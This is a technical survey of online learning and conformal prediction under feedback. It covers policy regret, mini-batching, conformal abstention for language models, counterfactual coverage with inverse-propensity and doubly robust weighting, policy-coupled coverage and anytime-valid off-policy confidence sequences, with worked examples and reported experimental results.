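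The player's ordinary regret is zero in this environment because, from round 2 onward, all actions lose the same amount on any given history. Feedback doesn't help either, because by the time the player sees a loss, the first move has already determined the losses in every later round, and the player can't go back and try a different first move for comparison.

A subtler environment defeats EXP3, a standard algorithm that assigns each action a probability and shifts probability toward actions that have done well. Suppose the environment copies EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to give it. According to Arora and colleagues, the probabilities then approach equality, and EXP3 keeps losing at a constant rate. If the player had instead stuck to any single action, its total loss would have grown more slowly than the number of rounds.

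### Holding an action for longer

The impossibility proof depends on an environment with unlimited memory, but environment B has a short memory. Apart from the special first round, its loss depends only on the current act and the previous one. An operator can therefore distinguish A from B by making the robot act boldly for ten rounds in a row. The robot loses 10 in A but at most 1 in B, where only the first of the ten rounds can cause a loss.

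A two-round trial would be enough if the operator knew that B's memory was one round long. A longer trial also works when the memory is somewhat longer and the operator doesn't know its exact length. But if the environment turns out to be A, the longer trial causes ten losses, which is all that a target of 0.1 allows over 100 rounds. When each loss is a collision with a pedestrian, an operator may reasonably decline to run the trial.

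Arora and colleagues turn this idea into a general method called mini-batching. An environment has memory $m$ if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the previous $m$. An ordinary algorithm picks an action, and a wrapper repeats that action for a block of $\tau$ rounds. The wrapper then reports the block's average loss to the algorithm as if it were the loss of a single round. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, and $\tau$ is larger than $m$, the policy regret against any constant action is at most

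$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The algorithm makes only $T/\tau$ decisions, and each one counts for $\tau$ rounds, which gives the first term. The second term covers up to $m$ rounds at the start of each block, when the environment may still be reacting to the previous block. This can distort the comparison by at most 1 per round. After those $m$ rounds, the losses are the same as if the player had always taken the current action. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end.

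Longer blocks reduce the second term but slow down learning. For problems in which the learner sees only the loss of the action it took (called bandit problems), EXP3 has regret of order $\sqrt{J}$. The best block length then grows like $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret like $T^{2/3}$. More exactly, with $k$ actions the bound is

$$(m+1)\,(7k \ln k)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

plus terms that grow more slowly. The average policy regret per round therefore shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, which no algorithm can ensure in an environment that never forgets.

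But the bound is weak when there are few rounds or the environment has a long memory. With two actions, a memory of one round and a million rounds, the blocks are about 47 rounds long and the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. With 1,000 rounds, as in the example of A and B, the bound is over 400, or more than 0.4 per round. Patients who throw away their diaries probably remember for more than 100 rounds, but even with a memory of 100, the best block length, about 1,600, leaves a bound of 0.19 per round over a million rounds.

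If the operator knows $m$, the wrapper can ignore the losses in the first $m$ rounds of each block. The algorithm then needs a regret guarantee only for environments that don't react, because the losses it receives no longer depend on its earlier choices. Comparing against a policy that switches actions up to $s$ times, rather than a constant one, adds only about $s\tau$ to the bound.

In 2012, Arora and colleagues didn't know whether any method could beat $T^{2/3}$. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2014 result by Dekel and colleagues which implies that no method can in general, because bandit problems have a lower bound of the same order. Ordinary regret can be kept to order $\sqrt{T}$, so the best possible guarantee is weaker when it accounts for the environment's reactions, even if the environment's memory is short.

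### When the two measures conflict

An algorithm can have low policy regret and high ordinary regret, so policy regret is not simply the stricter measure. The 2018 paper proves this by constructing an environment in which any sequence of actions that does well on one measure must do badly on the other.

The construction uses rewards instead of losses, and the reward depends on the player's current action and the previous two:

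- If the previous two actions were the same and the player repeats them, the reward is 1/2.
- If the previous two actions were the same and the player now switches, the reward is 1.
- If the previous two actions were different, the reward is 0 whatever the player does.

A player that always repeats the same action earns 1/2 per round, which is the best anyone can do in the long run. Its ordinary regret is still about $T/2$, because on its history switching would have earned 1 in every round. A player that alternates between two actions earns nothing after the start. Its ordinary regret is close to zero, because on its history no other action would have earned anything, but its policy regret is about $T/2$.

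Tuning a system to minimize ordinary regret in this environment would push it toward the worst possible behavior. Such environments may be rare, however. The same paper proves that the conflict disappears when the other side also learns by a rule that changes its behavior gradually, as many standard algorithms do.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends policy regret to environments with hidden, changing states. A learner and an opponent play a series of episodes in which the state changes from step to step depending on both players' moves, and each player sees only partial signals of it. One motivating example is a self-driving car among human drivers. The opponent chooses its behavior for each episode by applying a fixed rule to the learner's last $m$ policies, so it settles into a stable response if the learner keeps one policy for $m$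 episodes. Policy regret compares the learner's performance with how well the best fixed policy would have done against the response it would have provoked.

The proposed algorithm also keeps one policy throughout each epoch, and the maximum epoch length doubles from one epoch to the next. It ends an epoch early if the data are inconsistent with the model that made the policy look good. For a fixed problem, its policy regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

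This is better than $T^{2/3}$, but it applies to a more predictable environment. In the 2012 setting, losses can change arbitrarily over time as long as the memory is short. In Arora's setting, the opponent's rule never changes, so evidence from early epochs stays useful. The rule must also respond smoothly to changes in the learner's policy, and the learner's observations must reveal how the environment works. People meet these conditions only partly. A driver who learns over several months that a certain car always gives way is changing their response rule, and a driver who cuts in once the gap exceeds some length isn't responding smoothly.

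### Language models that can decline to answer

By choosing the loss carefully, a researcher can also convert a bound on regret into a bound on the errors a system actually makes. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) does this for language models that are allowed to answer "I don't know".

For each question, the model drafts an answer, and a separate score between 0 and 1 measures confidence in it. The system gives the answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. If the system answers, the user responds with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If it abstains, nobody finds out whether the answer would have been right. The aim is to keep the share of given answers that are wrong close to a target $\alpha$. Lee and colleagues call this share the selective risk.

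Each of 1,000 possible thresholds is an action in a bandit problem. The system draws a threshold at random for each question and gradually shifts its probabilities toward thresholds with lower losses. A weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to the robot's $\lambda$) determines the losses. Lee and colleagues set it to $\sqrt{T}$. For a target of 10% and 60,000 questions, the losses are:

| Outcome | Loss | Value |
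|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | $0$ | 0 |
| Wrong answer | $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ | 0.996 |
| Abstention | $(1+\lambda\alpha)/(1+\lambda)$ | 0.104 |

Abstaining on ten questions loses 1.04. Answering all ten with one mistake loses slightly less, 0.996, but with two mistakes it loses 1.99. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the error rate is near or below the target.

The conversion compares the system with a threshold so high that it never answers. Suppose that out of $T$ questions the system answers $N$ and gets $W$ wrong. Always abstaining would lose $(1+\lambda\alpha)/(1+\lambda)$ on every question. Subtracting that from the system's own loss leaves

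$$\frac{\lambda W - (1+\lambda\alpha)N}{1+\lambda} \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_T.$$

The inequality holds because $\mathrm{Reg}_T$ is the regret against the best threshold, which is at least as large as the regret against any particular one. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{W}{N} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{N}.$$

The left side is the share of the answers users actually received that were wrong. With $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$ and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, this share approaches the target or stays below it, provided that the system keeps answering a reasonable fraction of the questions.

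That proviso matters if the confidence score is poor. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 44.5% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the maximum confidence score, and 14.8% of those were wrong, so no threshold could separate the wrong ones from the rest. For lower target error rates, the system moved toward abstaining on everything, and the error rate among the few answers it gave exceeded the target. The theorem permits this because the last term of the bound is large when $N$ is small.

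Learning about 1,000 thresholds from one reaction at a time would be slow, so Lee and colleagues use a technique called feedback unlocking. If the system gives an answer whose confidence score is 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have given the same answer, so one reaction provides the loss for all of them. If the system abstains, every threshold above 0.7 would also have abstained. Feedback unlocking reduces the regret bound from order $\sqrt{T|\mathcal{H}|\ln|\mathcal{H}|}$ to order $\sqrt{T\ln|\mathcal{H}|}$, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 32.

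They tested the method on streams that mixed Natural Questions with TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. The target was 10% and each stream had 60,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong:

| Share of questions from Natural Questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mixed throughout | 7.0 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4, TriviaQA first | 7.2 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
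| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed throughout | 8.2 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA first | 8.4 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 12.4 |

The figures above 10% are consistent with the theorem, which at this length allows about 15% (with 95% confidence) for a system that answers everything, and more for one that abstains. The average also combines two very different error rates. Between 16% and 21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, against 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. A user who asked only hard questions would have had an error rate far above the target in every column.

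The thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback came from another language model, which agreed with human annotators on about 92% of a sample of some 4,300 responses. The bound applies to errors as measured by this feedback. With a target of 10%, disagreement of 8% means the true error rate could differ considerably from the measured one.

### Labels revealed only by a hit

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) applies the same approach to prediction sets, such as a set of possible labels for a photograph. The system learns the true label only if the set contains it. This happens when a person picks the right label from a shortlist and otherwise reports only that it is missing.

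The system gets less information from a miss than from a hit, even though misses are when it most needs correcting. After a hit, it observes the true label and can compute which of its possible thresholds would have hit or missed. After a miss, it can infer only that every smaller set would also have missed, not how much larger the set should have been.

Yang and colleagues again compare the system with an option that can't fail, here the set of all labels. For a target miss rate $\alpha$ below one half, the loss is $\alpha(2-\alpha)$ for a hit and $1-\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for a miss, apart from a small adjustment for set size that shrinks as the run gets longer. Their stated bound on the miss rate's excess over $\alpha$ consists of the regret per round and a remainder. But the remainder, as they define it, contains the excess itself, which cancels from both sides, so the bound as written doesn't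 limit the miss rate.

The comparison does yield a usable bound if we carry it out directly. Each miss loses $(1-\alpha)(1-2\alpha)$ more than a hit, and the full label set never misses, so

$$\text{miss rate} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T/T + C_1}{(1-\alpha)(1-2\alpha)},$$

where $C_1$ is the contribution of the size adjustment. If the regret per round and $C_1$ both shrink to zero, the miss rate does too. This is stronger than the promised limit of $\alpha$, but it isn't obviously desirable, because a system that almost never misses may be issuing sets that are much too large.

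On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the target miss rate was 15% and each run had 50,000 rounds. The miss rate approached the target both with stable data and when the scoring function changed during the run. A method given every true label also approached the target, with smaller sets. On a smaller dataset of noise measurements from aircraft wings, with a target of 10%, the new method missed less often than permitted and issued larger sets than the method given every label. The theory explains little of the ImageNet result, because with the 200 thresholds used there, the regret bound still allows a miss rate above 60% after 50,000 rounds. Yang and colleagues believe their bound may not be tight.

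### Users who adapt

Both bounds on realized errors hold in a reactive environment, with no assumption about how users respond to the system, because each compares the system with an alternative whose loss is the same whatever data arrive. A system that always abstains has the same loss on every question, so regret and policy regret against it are equal regardless of which questions users would have asked it. Likewise, the set of all labels always contains the correct one.

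For any other threshold, the two measures can diverge as they did in environment B. Suppose a help desk uses the abstaining model with a target of 10%. If the model had answered everything from the first day, users would have brought it all their questions, and it would have been wrong 5% of the time. Instead it abstained often in its first weeks, so people with simple questions went elsewhere, and the model would get 30% of the remaining questions wrong.

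With the losses in the earlier table, abstaining loses 0.104 per question. Answering everything would lose 0.299 per question on the questions in the log, so a system that now almost always abstains has a regret of about −0.195 per question against that policy. Answering everything from the start would have lost 0.050 per question, so the system's policy regret is about +0.054 in the long run. An operator who relied on regret would conclude that abstaining was justified, although abstaining had driven away the questions that the model could answer.

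Lee and colleagues tested their method against simulated users who respond to it. In one test, with a target error rate of 20%, a language model used the system's past decisions to choose questions meant to make it fail. It began with only hard questions, which made the system abstain more, and later mixed in easy questions on which the confidence score was low. The error rate stayed under control. In another test, a simulated user asked about passages of text, and the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with a target of 10% and a rate of about 19% without abstention. These results support the bound on realized errors, but they don't show which fixed threshold would have worked best for such users if used from the start.

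Mini-batching could address that question in principle, by keeping each threshold in use long enough for users to adjust to it, but it would be very slow with 1,000 thresholds. Even if users remembered only the previous question, the bound for EXP3 after a million questions would be 0.73 per question, which is almost useless when the largest possible loss is 1. With ten thresholds, the bound would be about 0.11. Feedback unlocking would help much less than before, because two thresholds that give the same result on one question may give different results on the next, and users would then respond to them differently.

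A help desk serves many users at once, so it could instead run an experiment like the clinic's two rosters, randomly assigning each new user to one fixed threshold and keeping them on it. This works as long as users on different thresholds don't influence each other. If users tell their colleagues that the system never answers, the help desk would have to assign whole offices rather than individual users.

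## Recommendations and the actions that were not taken

The help desk's experiment permanently assigns each user to one policy. A less demanding kind of randomization takes place within a single run. If a recommender picks each item with a known, nonzero probability, it occasionally tries every option, even those it rates poorly. Qiao and colleagues use these trials to keep prediction sets accurate for actions a system rarely takes.

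Suppose a film site recommends either a comedy or a horror film at each visit, and the visitor then rates it. Before choosing, the site produces a prediction set for each film, such as "between three and five stars". The visitor has a potential rating for each film, but the site observes only the rating of the one it recommended.

### Three ways to count misses

Coverage can now mean three different things. Realized coverage is the share of all rounds in which the chosen action's set contained the outcome. Action-conditional coverage is a separate figure for each action, calculated only from the rounds in which the system chose it. Counterfactual coverage of an action $a$ is the share of all rounds in which its set $C_t(a)$ contained the outcome $Y_t(a)$ that it had or would have had:

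$$\mathrm{CCov}_T(a) = \frac{\text{number of rounds } t \le T \text{ with } Y_t(a) \in C_t(a)}{T}.$$

The site can read the first two figures off its log, but not the third.

Say that half of 1,000 visits come from horror fans, whose ratings of the horror film are easy to predict, and half from other people, whose ratings are hard to predict. The site recommends the horror film with probability 0.9 to fans and 0.1 to others. Its sets for that film miss 2% of fans' ratings and 40% of other people's. The sets for the comedy miss 14% in both groups. On average this gives:

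| | Fans | Others | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Horror film recommended | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Misses in those visits | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Comedy recommended | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Misses in those visits | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Misses if every visitor had seen the horror film | 10 | 200 | 210 |

The site's sets missed 99 times in 1,000 visits, so they met a target of 90% realized coverage. For the horror film, the log contains 29 misses in 500 recommendations, or 5.8%. If the site had recommended the film on every visit, the film's sets would have missed 21% of the time. An operator who checked the films separately might narrow the sets for the horror film, although they are already far too narrow for half the visitors.

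### What survives selection and what doesn't

The guarantee on realized coverage still holds, whatever rule picks the actions. Qiao and colleagues prove this for adaptive conformal inference using the same telescoping sum as in the robot example, since that sum includes only the misses that occurred. With the starting rate and step size from the share-price example, the number of misses again stays within 181 of its target, which is 0.9 percentage points over 20,000 rounds.

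Counterfactual coverage can fail permanently. To prove this, Qiao and colleagues construct an environment with two equally common contexts and two actions. Every outcome is normally distributed around the same mean. The first action's outcomes have the smaller spread in one context, and the second action's do in the other. The system chooses the action with the smaller spread with probability 3/4, so each action's log contains too many rounds from the context where its outcomes vary less.

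If the two standard deviations are 1 and 2, for instance, an interval that covers 90% of an action's logged outcomes covers about 84% of its outcomes over all rounds. A longer log doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the distribution of logged outcomes.

The theorem covers the case where the actions differ only slightly. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference between two actions' outcome distributions in the same context, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a method calibrates each action on its own logged outcomes, then in this environment the expected error in counterfactual coverage for the worst-affected action is at least a constant times $\rho$, minus a term that measures how imprecisely the method tracks the log. This lower bound rises as the method tracks the log more precisely, which leaves less room for its counterfactual coverage to be correct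 by chance.

### Weighting each miss by its propensity

Survey statisticians have corrected for this since the 1950s with inverse-propensity weighting. An action's propensity is the probability that the system chose it in that situation, and the method counts each logged miss as one divided by the propensity of the action taken. The site recommended the horror film to only one in ten of the other visitors, so each of the 20 misses among them counts as ten. The weighted count is $9/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 210$, or 21% of 1,000 visits, which matches the true rate.

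Qiao and colleagues build this into the online update. The system keeps a separate working miss rate $\alpha_t(a)$ for each action, and after every round it computes

$$Z_t(a) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}}{\pi_t(a)}\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_t \notin C_t(a)\}, \qquad \alpha_{t+1}(a) = \alpha_t(a) + \gamma\,\bigl(\alpha - Z_t(a)\bigr),$$

where $a_t$ is the chosen action, $\pi_t(a)$ is the propensity and $\alpha$ is the target miss rate. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. If we average $Z_t(a)$ over the system's random choice, with the past and the current context held fixed, we get exactly the probability that $a$'s set would have missed.

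The weights can cause large, sudden changes in the working rate. With 20,000 rounds and a lowest propensity of 0.025, the theory recommends a step size of about 0.0011. A miss at that propensity has a weight of 40 and lowers the working rate by about 0.045, for example from 0.1 to 0.055. It then takes 399 rounds without a miss to return to 0.1.

The propensities also have to be right. If the site's software wrongly records every propensity as 0.5, the weighted count becomes $29/0.5 = 58$, or 5.8% of visits, which is the uncorrected figure from the log.

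### Adding a model of the misses

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model of the outcomes. Here the model predicts the probability $\hat\mu_t(a)$ that action $a$'s set will miss in the current context, and the update uses

$$Z^{\mathrm{DR}}_t(a) = \hat\mu_t(a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t = a\}}{\hat\pi_t(a)}\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{Y_t \notin C_t(a)\} - \hat\mu_t(a)\bigr),$$

where $\hat\pi_t(a)$ is the recorded or estimated propensity. The model supplies a first estimate for every action, and the logged outcomes correct it. Writing $\mu_t(a)$ for the true probability of a miss, the bias that remains in a round is

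$$\frac{(\hat\mu_t - \mu_t)(\hat\pi_t - \pi_t)}{\hat\pi_t},$$

which is zero if either the model or the propensities are correct.

We can try this on the film site with its wrong propensities of 0.5. If the model predicts misses for 2% of fans and 35% of others (the true rate for others is 40%), the estimate over all visits is 19%, close to the true 21%. But if the model predicts 5.8% for everyone, the estimate is 5.8% again, because the model and the propensities both ignore the difference between fans and others, so their errors don't offset each other.

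### Assumptions and the rate of error

The weighted method requires no hidden confounders, meaning that the choice of action must be unrelated to the potential outcomes, given the logged context and history. Suppose a curator at the film site swaps in the horror film for people who have just asked her for something frightening. If the log doesn't record the request, their ratings look like typical ones, and no weighting by recorded propensities can correct for that. The condition holds by design in an automated system that logs all its inputs and randomizes with known probabilities.

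It also requires positivity, which means that every action must have at least some minimum probability $\pi_{\min}$ of being chosen in every context. If the site never recommended the horror film to the other visitors, the weighted estimate would be 1% and nothing in the log would reveal the error. Positivity excludes some popular learning algorithms. Upper-confidence-bound methods always pick the action with the most optimistic estimate, so every other action has a propensity of zero. Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, which can shrink toward zero as evidence accumulates.

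With $K$ actions, known propensities and a suitable step size, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\max_a \bigl|\mathrm{CCov}_T(a) - (1-\alpha)\bigr| \le C\,\bigl(\sqrt{r} + r\bigr), \qquad r = \frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{T\pi_{\min}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the choice of step size. The quantity $T\pi_{\min}$ acts as a sample size. With 20,000 rounds it is 500 if $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.025, but only 20 if $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.001. Once it is large, halving the error takes four times as many rounds or four times as much exploration. Qiao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, provided we exclude methods that get their coverage by mixing all-inclusive sets with empty ones.

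Unlike the bound on realized coverage, the bound on counterfactual coverage can fail in an unlucky run. The environment may still depend on the entire past in any way, because the argument relies only on the system's own randomness. The bound also applies to an average over contexts, so the horror film's sets could reach 90% counterfactual coverage by covering 99% of fans' ratings and 81% of everyone else's.

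### How large the gap is in practice

Qiao and colleagues ran most of their tests for 20,000 rounds with a target of 90%. In the first simulation, two actions have different average outcomes, and which average is higher depends on the context. The system usually takes the action whose average is closer to zero and chooses at random 5% of the time. In the second simulation, the actions differ in the spread of their outcomes instead of the average. The table gives the error in counterfactual coverage for the worst-affected action, in percentage points.

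| Setting | Adaptive conformal inference | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages differ | 25.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Spreads differ | 23.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Twenty actions | 41.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Averages differ, wrong propensities | 25.2 | 25.2 | 3.0 |
| Open Bandit, women's items | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Open Bandit, men's items | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Share portfolio | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

In one reported case with a lowest propensity of 0.001, the unweighted method's 90% sets covered only about 42% of outcomes for the worst-affected action.

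The unweighted method's errors come from context-dependent selection rather than from how rarely an action is chosen. In a test with five actions, the method was off by 18.6 points for an action that the system chose in half of all rounds, but by less than 1 point for two actions that it chose only 5% of the time. The system picked those two purely at random, so the contexts in which it tried them were typical.

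Prediction sets can also influence which action a system chooses. In one test, the system favored actions with narrow sets. When the actions' outcomes had different spreads, the unweighted method was off by 29.0 points and the doubly robust method by 3.0. When the spreads were equal, the unweighted method was off by 0.8 points and did better than both corrected methods.

The gaps in the last three rows of the table are far smaller, with or without weights. The Open Bandit data come from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, but the outcomes in this test are artificial. Qiao and colleagues estimated click rates for 15 items and four groups of users, then drew outcomes from normal distributions around those rates, so they know the outcomes even for items that nobody was shown. If the artificial outcomes resemble the real ones, selection bias is a minor problem on ZOZOTOWN, and an operator would gain little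 by correcting for it.

The operator could also get much larger errors by using the wrong propensities. When the weighted method received equal propensities for all 15 items instead of the true ones, its error rose from 2.7 to 22.8 points on men's items and from 2.4 to 20.2 on women's. The unweighted method doesn't use propensities, and its error stayed at about 2.5. The doubly robust variant had errors of only 3.7 and 2.5 points, but it depends on its outcome model. In a simulation with ten contexts and wrong propensities, its error was 30.6 points when the model treated all the contexts as one, compared with 5.8 when the model distinguished between them.

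Exploration also increases losses. With ten actions, raising the lowest propensity from 0.001 to 0.05 cut the doubly robust variant's error from 22.6 to 2.0 points, but multiplied the average loss from choosing inferior actions by about 23. At the lowest level of exploration, a simpler method that reweights each action's last 500 outcomes had a lower error, at 14.9 points. The simpler method was also more accurate when outcomes arrived 1,000 rounds late, with an error of 3.8 points against 13.7 for the doubly robust variant.

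A good enough prediction model makes the correction unnecessary. Qiao and colleagues repeated one simulation after dividing each prediction error by its true standard deviation in that context. The unweighted method's error fell from 28.3 points to 0.7, lower than the weighted method's 1.4. Once the errors have the same distribution in every context, it no longer matters which contexts are in an action's log. In practice the true standard deviations are unknown, and with a crude estimate of them the unweighted method's error was still 11.6 points.

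### One step away from the path taken

Qiao and colleagues state that their framework identifies "one-step potential outcomes at the realized history" and not what would have happened under another sequence of actions. If a visitor has been shown comedies for a year, counterfactual coverage concerns the rating that visitor would give a horror film tonight. It does not address what would have happened if the visitor had been shown horror films all year. The visitor might then rate the film differently, or might already have canceled the subscription.

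The difference can be very large. In environment B from the discussion of regret, a bold act causes a loss only in the first round or directly after a cautious act. If a robot acts boldly at random in 10% of rounds, the previous round was cautious 90% of the time. Weighting the logged losses gives an average loss of 0.9 for acting boldly, which is the correct answer to the one-step question. But a robot that always acted boldly would have had only one loss in the whole run. Like regret, counterfactual coverage scores each alternative on the history that the system itself produced.

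The main simulations can't show how much this matters, because each outcome depends on the current context and action, not on earlier recommendations.

### Covering only the outcome that will occur

Zheng and Jin take a different view of what the sets should cover. They argue that a decision-maker needs policy-coupled coverage, which requires the outcome of the action that the sets lead the decision-maker to take to lie in that action's set with probability at least 90%.

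They assume a cautious decision-maker who finds the worst outcome in each action's set and takes the action whose worst outcome is best. In their test on email marketing, sending an email is worth 0.90 if the customer then visits the shop's website and 0.10 otherwise. Not sending one is worth 0.25 if the customer visits anyway and 0.40 otherwise. If the set for sending contains only "visits", its worst case is 0.90 and the shop sends the email. If the set also contains "doesn't visit", its worst case drops to 0.10, and the shop doesn't send the email because not sending is worth at least 0.25.

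Policy-coupled coverage makes the chosen action's worst case a floor that the shop will meet or exceed with 90% probability. Zheng and Jin prove that if the decision-maker knows only that this coverage holds, the cautious rule is the best one under the least favorable conditions consistent with it. They also prove that with the best possible prediction sets, the cautious rule achieves as high an average floor as any policy could, so nothing is lost by working through prediction sets.

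The proof of the second result shows the disagreement with counterfactual coverage concretely. It starts with the best policy and the floor that policy guarantees. The policy's chosen action gets the set of all outcomes at or above that floor, and every other action gets the set of all possible outcomes. The cautious rule then does as well as the original policy, although the sets for the other actions contain no information. At the film site, a set of "one to five stars" for the horror film would be adequate for visitors who will get the comedy, but useless to a distributor who wants to know what those visitors would think of the horror film.

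Neither property implies the other. A method can satisfy policy-coupled coverage with sets that are always wrong for the actions it doesn't choose. 90% counterfactual coverage for each action doesn't protect a physician who is drawn to whichever treatment has an over-optimistic set, as in the earlier example. Which property is right depends on what the sets are for. Zheng and Jin's argument for theirs applies to someone who wants a guaranteed minimum. A site that only wanted the highest average rating would have little reason to decide by worst cases.

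The two also need different evidence. If a system follows the cautious rule throughout a run, the share of rounds in which the chosen action's set contained the outcome is its realized coverage, which adaptive conformal inference already controls in the long run. Zheng and Jin want the guarantee before the new rule has made any decisions, using records from an older policy. The rule depends on the sets, and the sets have to cover the outcomes that the rule produces, so they break this circularity by dividing the records into three parts. They fit a model of the outcomes on the first part, then use the second to choose a rule, which they freeze. They keep only the records in the third part where the old policy took the action that the frozen rule would take, weight them by inverse propensity, and adjust the sets until the coverage is high enough.

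This gives a guarantee for a new case drawn from the same population as the records, whereas Qiao and colleagues allow the population to drift and the logging policy to learn. The cautious rule is deterministic except for ties, so a site that always followed it would violate positivity, and its log could no longer be used to estimate counterfactual coverage for the films it did not recommend.

The email test used 64,000 customers from a randomized marketing experiment in which a third received no email. Zheng and Jin compared their method with one that ignores the effect of the email and builds a single set for each customer. Their method kept coverage close to the target and had a higher average floor, partly because it recommended emailing more customers at the looser targets. They report the floor, not the value the shop would have obtained, so the test doesn't establish how much more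 the shop would have earned.

Policy-coupled coverage is an average over actions. Suppose the shop emails one customer in ten, and the sets cover 95% of outcomes for customers it leaves alone but only 45% for those it emails. Overall coverage is still 90%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires coverage separately for each action that the sets induce, in a setting where actions don't change outcomes. Under this stricter requirement, cases near the boundary between a specialized action and the default may need larger sets, or may have to fall back on the default.

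### Judging a rival policy while the system runs

An operator who is thinking of replacing a policy usually cares about the rival's average performance more than about its prediction sets. Estimating this from another policy's log is called off-policy evaluation. It uses the same weights, except that the numerator is now the probability with which the rival would have chosen the logged action. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, show how to do it continuously, while the current policy is still running and learning. (A contextual bandit is a bandit problem in which a context arrives before each choice, as at the film site.)

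An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who checks the interval every morning and switches policies the first time the rival looks better has many chances to be misled by luck. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each round, that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability, so the operator can check as often as desired and stop at any time.

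The construction is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose the film site shows the horror film to non-fans with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 if the visitor likes the film and 0 otherwise. The rival policy would always show it. A skeptic claims that only 30% of non-fans would like it. We start with a capital of 1 and bet against that claim at every visit by a non-fan. The weighted reward is 10 if the site shows the film and the visitor likes it, and 0 otherwise. With a stake of 0.1, each visit multiplies our capital by

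$$1 + 0.1 \times (\text{weighted reward} - 0.3),$$

which is 1.97 for a liked film and 0.97 otherwise. If the claim is true, the first case has probability $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, and the capital stays the same on average. In a fair game of this kind, the probability of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20 is at most 1 in 20. If our capital does reach 20, we can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence, no matter when we stop.

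The lower end of the confidence sequence is the smallest value that such bets have not yet ruled out. If half of non-fans would like the film, ruling out 30% with this stake takes about 600 of their visits. Waudby-Smith and colleagues adjust the stake as data arrive. The intervals are valid for any stake that depends only on past data and stays small enough to keep the capital positive.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) used an earlier version of the method that assumed a fixed logging policy and independent rounds. Waudby-Smith and colleagues drop both assumptions. They also add a doubly robust version, which narrows the intervals in long runs if a model predicts the rewards well, though the intervals can be wider at the start.

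They make a weaker positivity assumption than Qiao and colleagues do. Every action that the rival might take must have some chance of being chosen, but that chance needs no fixed minimum over the whole run. This matters when a few people have very low propensities. In one of their examples, a trial gives most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most of the weights are then 5, so intervals based on the largest possible weight of 1,000 would be needlessly wide. Their intervals depend on the observed variance instead.

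An operator can wait to switch to the rival until the lower limit of the confidence sequence for the rival's value exceeds the current policy's value. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses the same sequences to look for the best of several policies. If the rival's value changes over time, a different kind of confidence sequence tracks its average value so far. In a simulation with an abrupt change after 1,000 rounds, these intervals still contained the true average, but intervals designed for a constant value no longer did.

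All of this assumes that earlier actions don't affect later contexts or rewards, though earlier contexts may. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that without this assumption the intervals still cover a well-defined quantity, but one that is counterfactual only conditional on the past. For the film site, that quantity is how much visitors would like a horror film on a given night after a history of mostly comedies. The gate could open because horror was new to them, and the ratings could then fall once they were shown nothing else. To learn this before switching everyone, the site would have to put some visitors on the rival policy and keep them there.

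## Bounding a new policy's risk from the old policy's records

An operator often has to decide whether to deploy an untested policy whose losses must stay within some tolerance. Usually the only evidence is the log of the policy already in use.

### Choosing a setting before deployment

The robot's controller adjusts its boldness $\lambda$ after each round, using only the loss it has just incurred. Lekeufack and colleagues also give a batch version, which fixes $\lambda$ once, before deployment, using $n$ calibration cases. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss in case $i$ under setting $\lambda$. For a tolerance $\alpha$, the batch version picks the boldest $\lambda$ that satisfies

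$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

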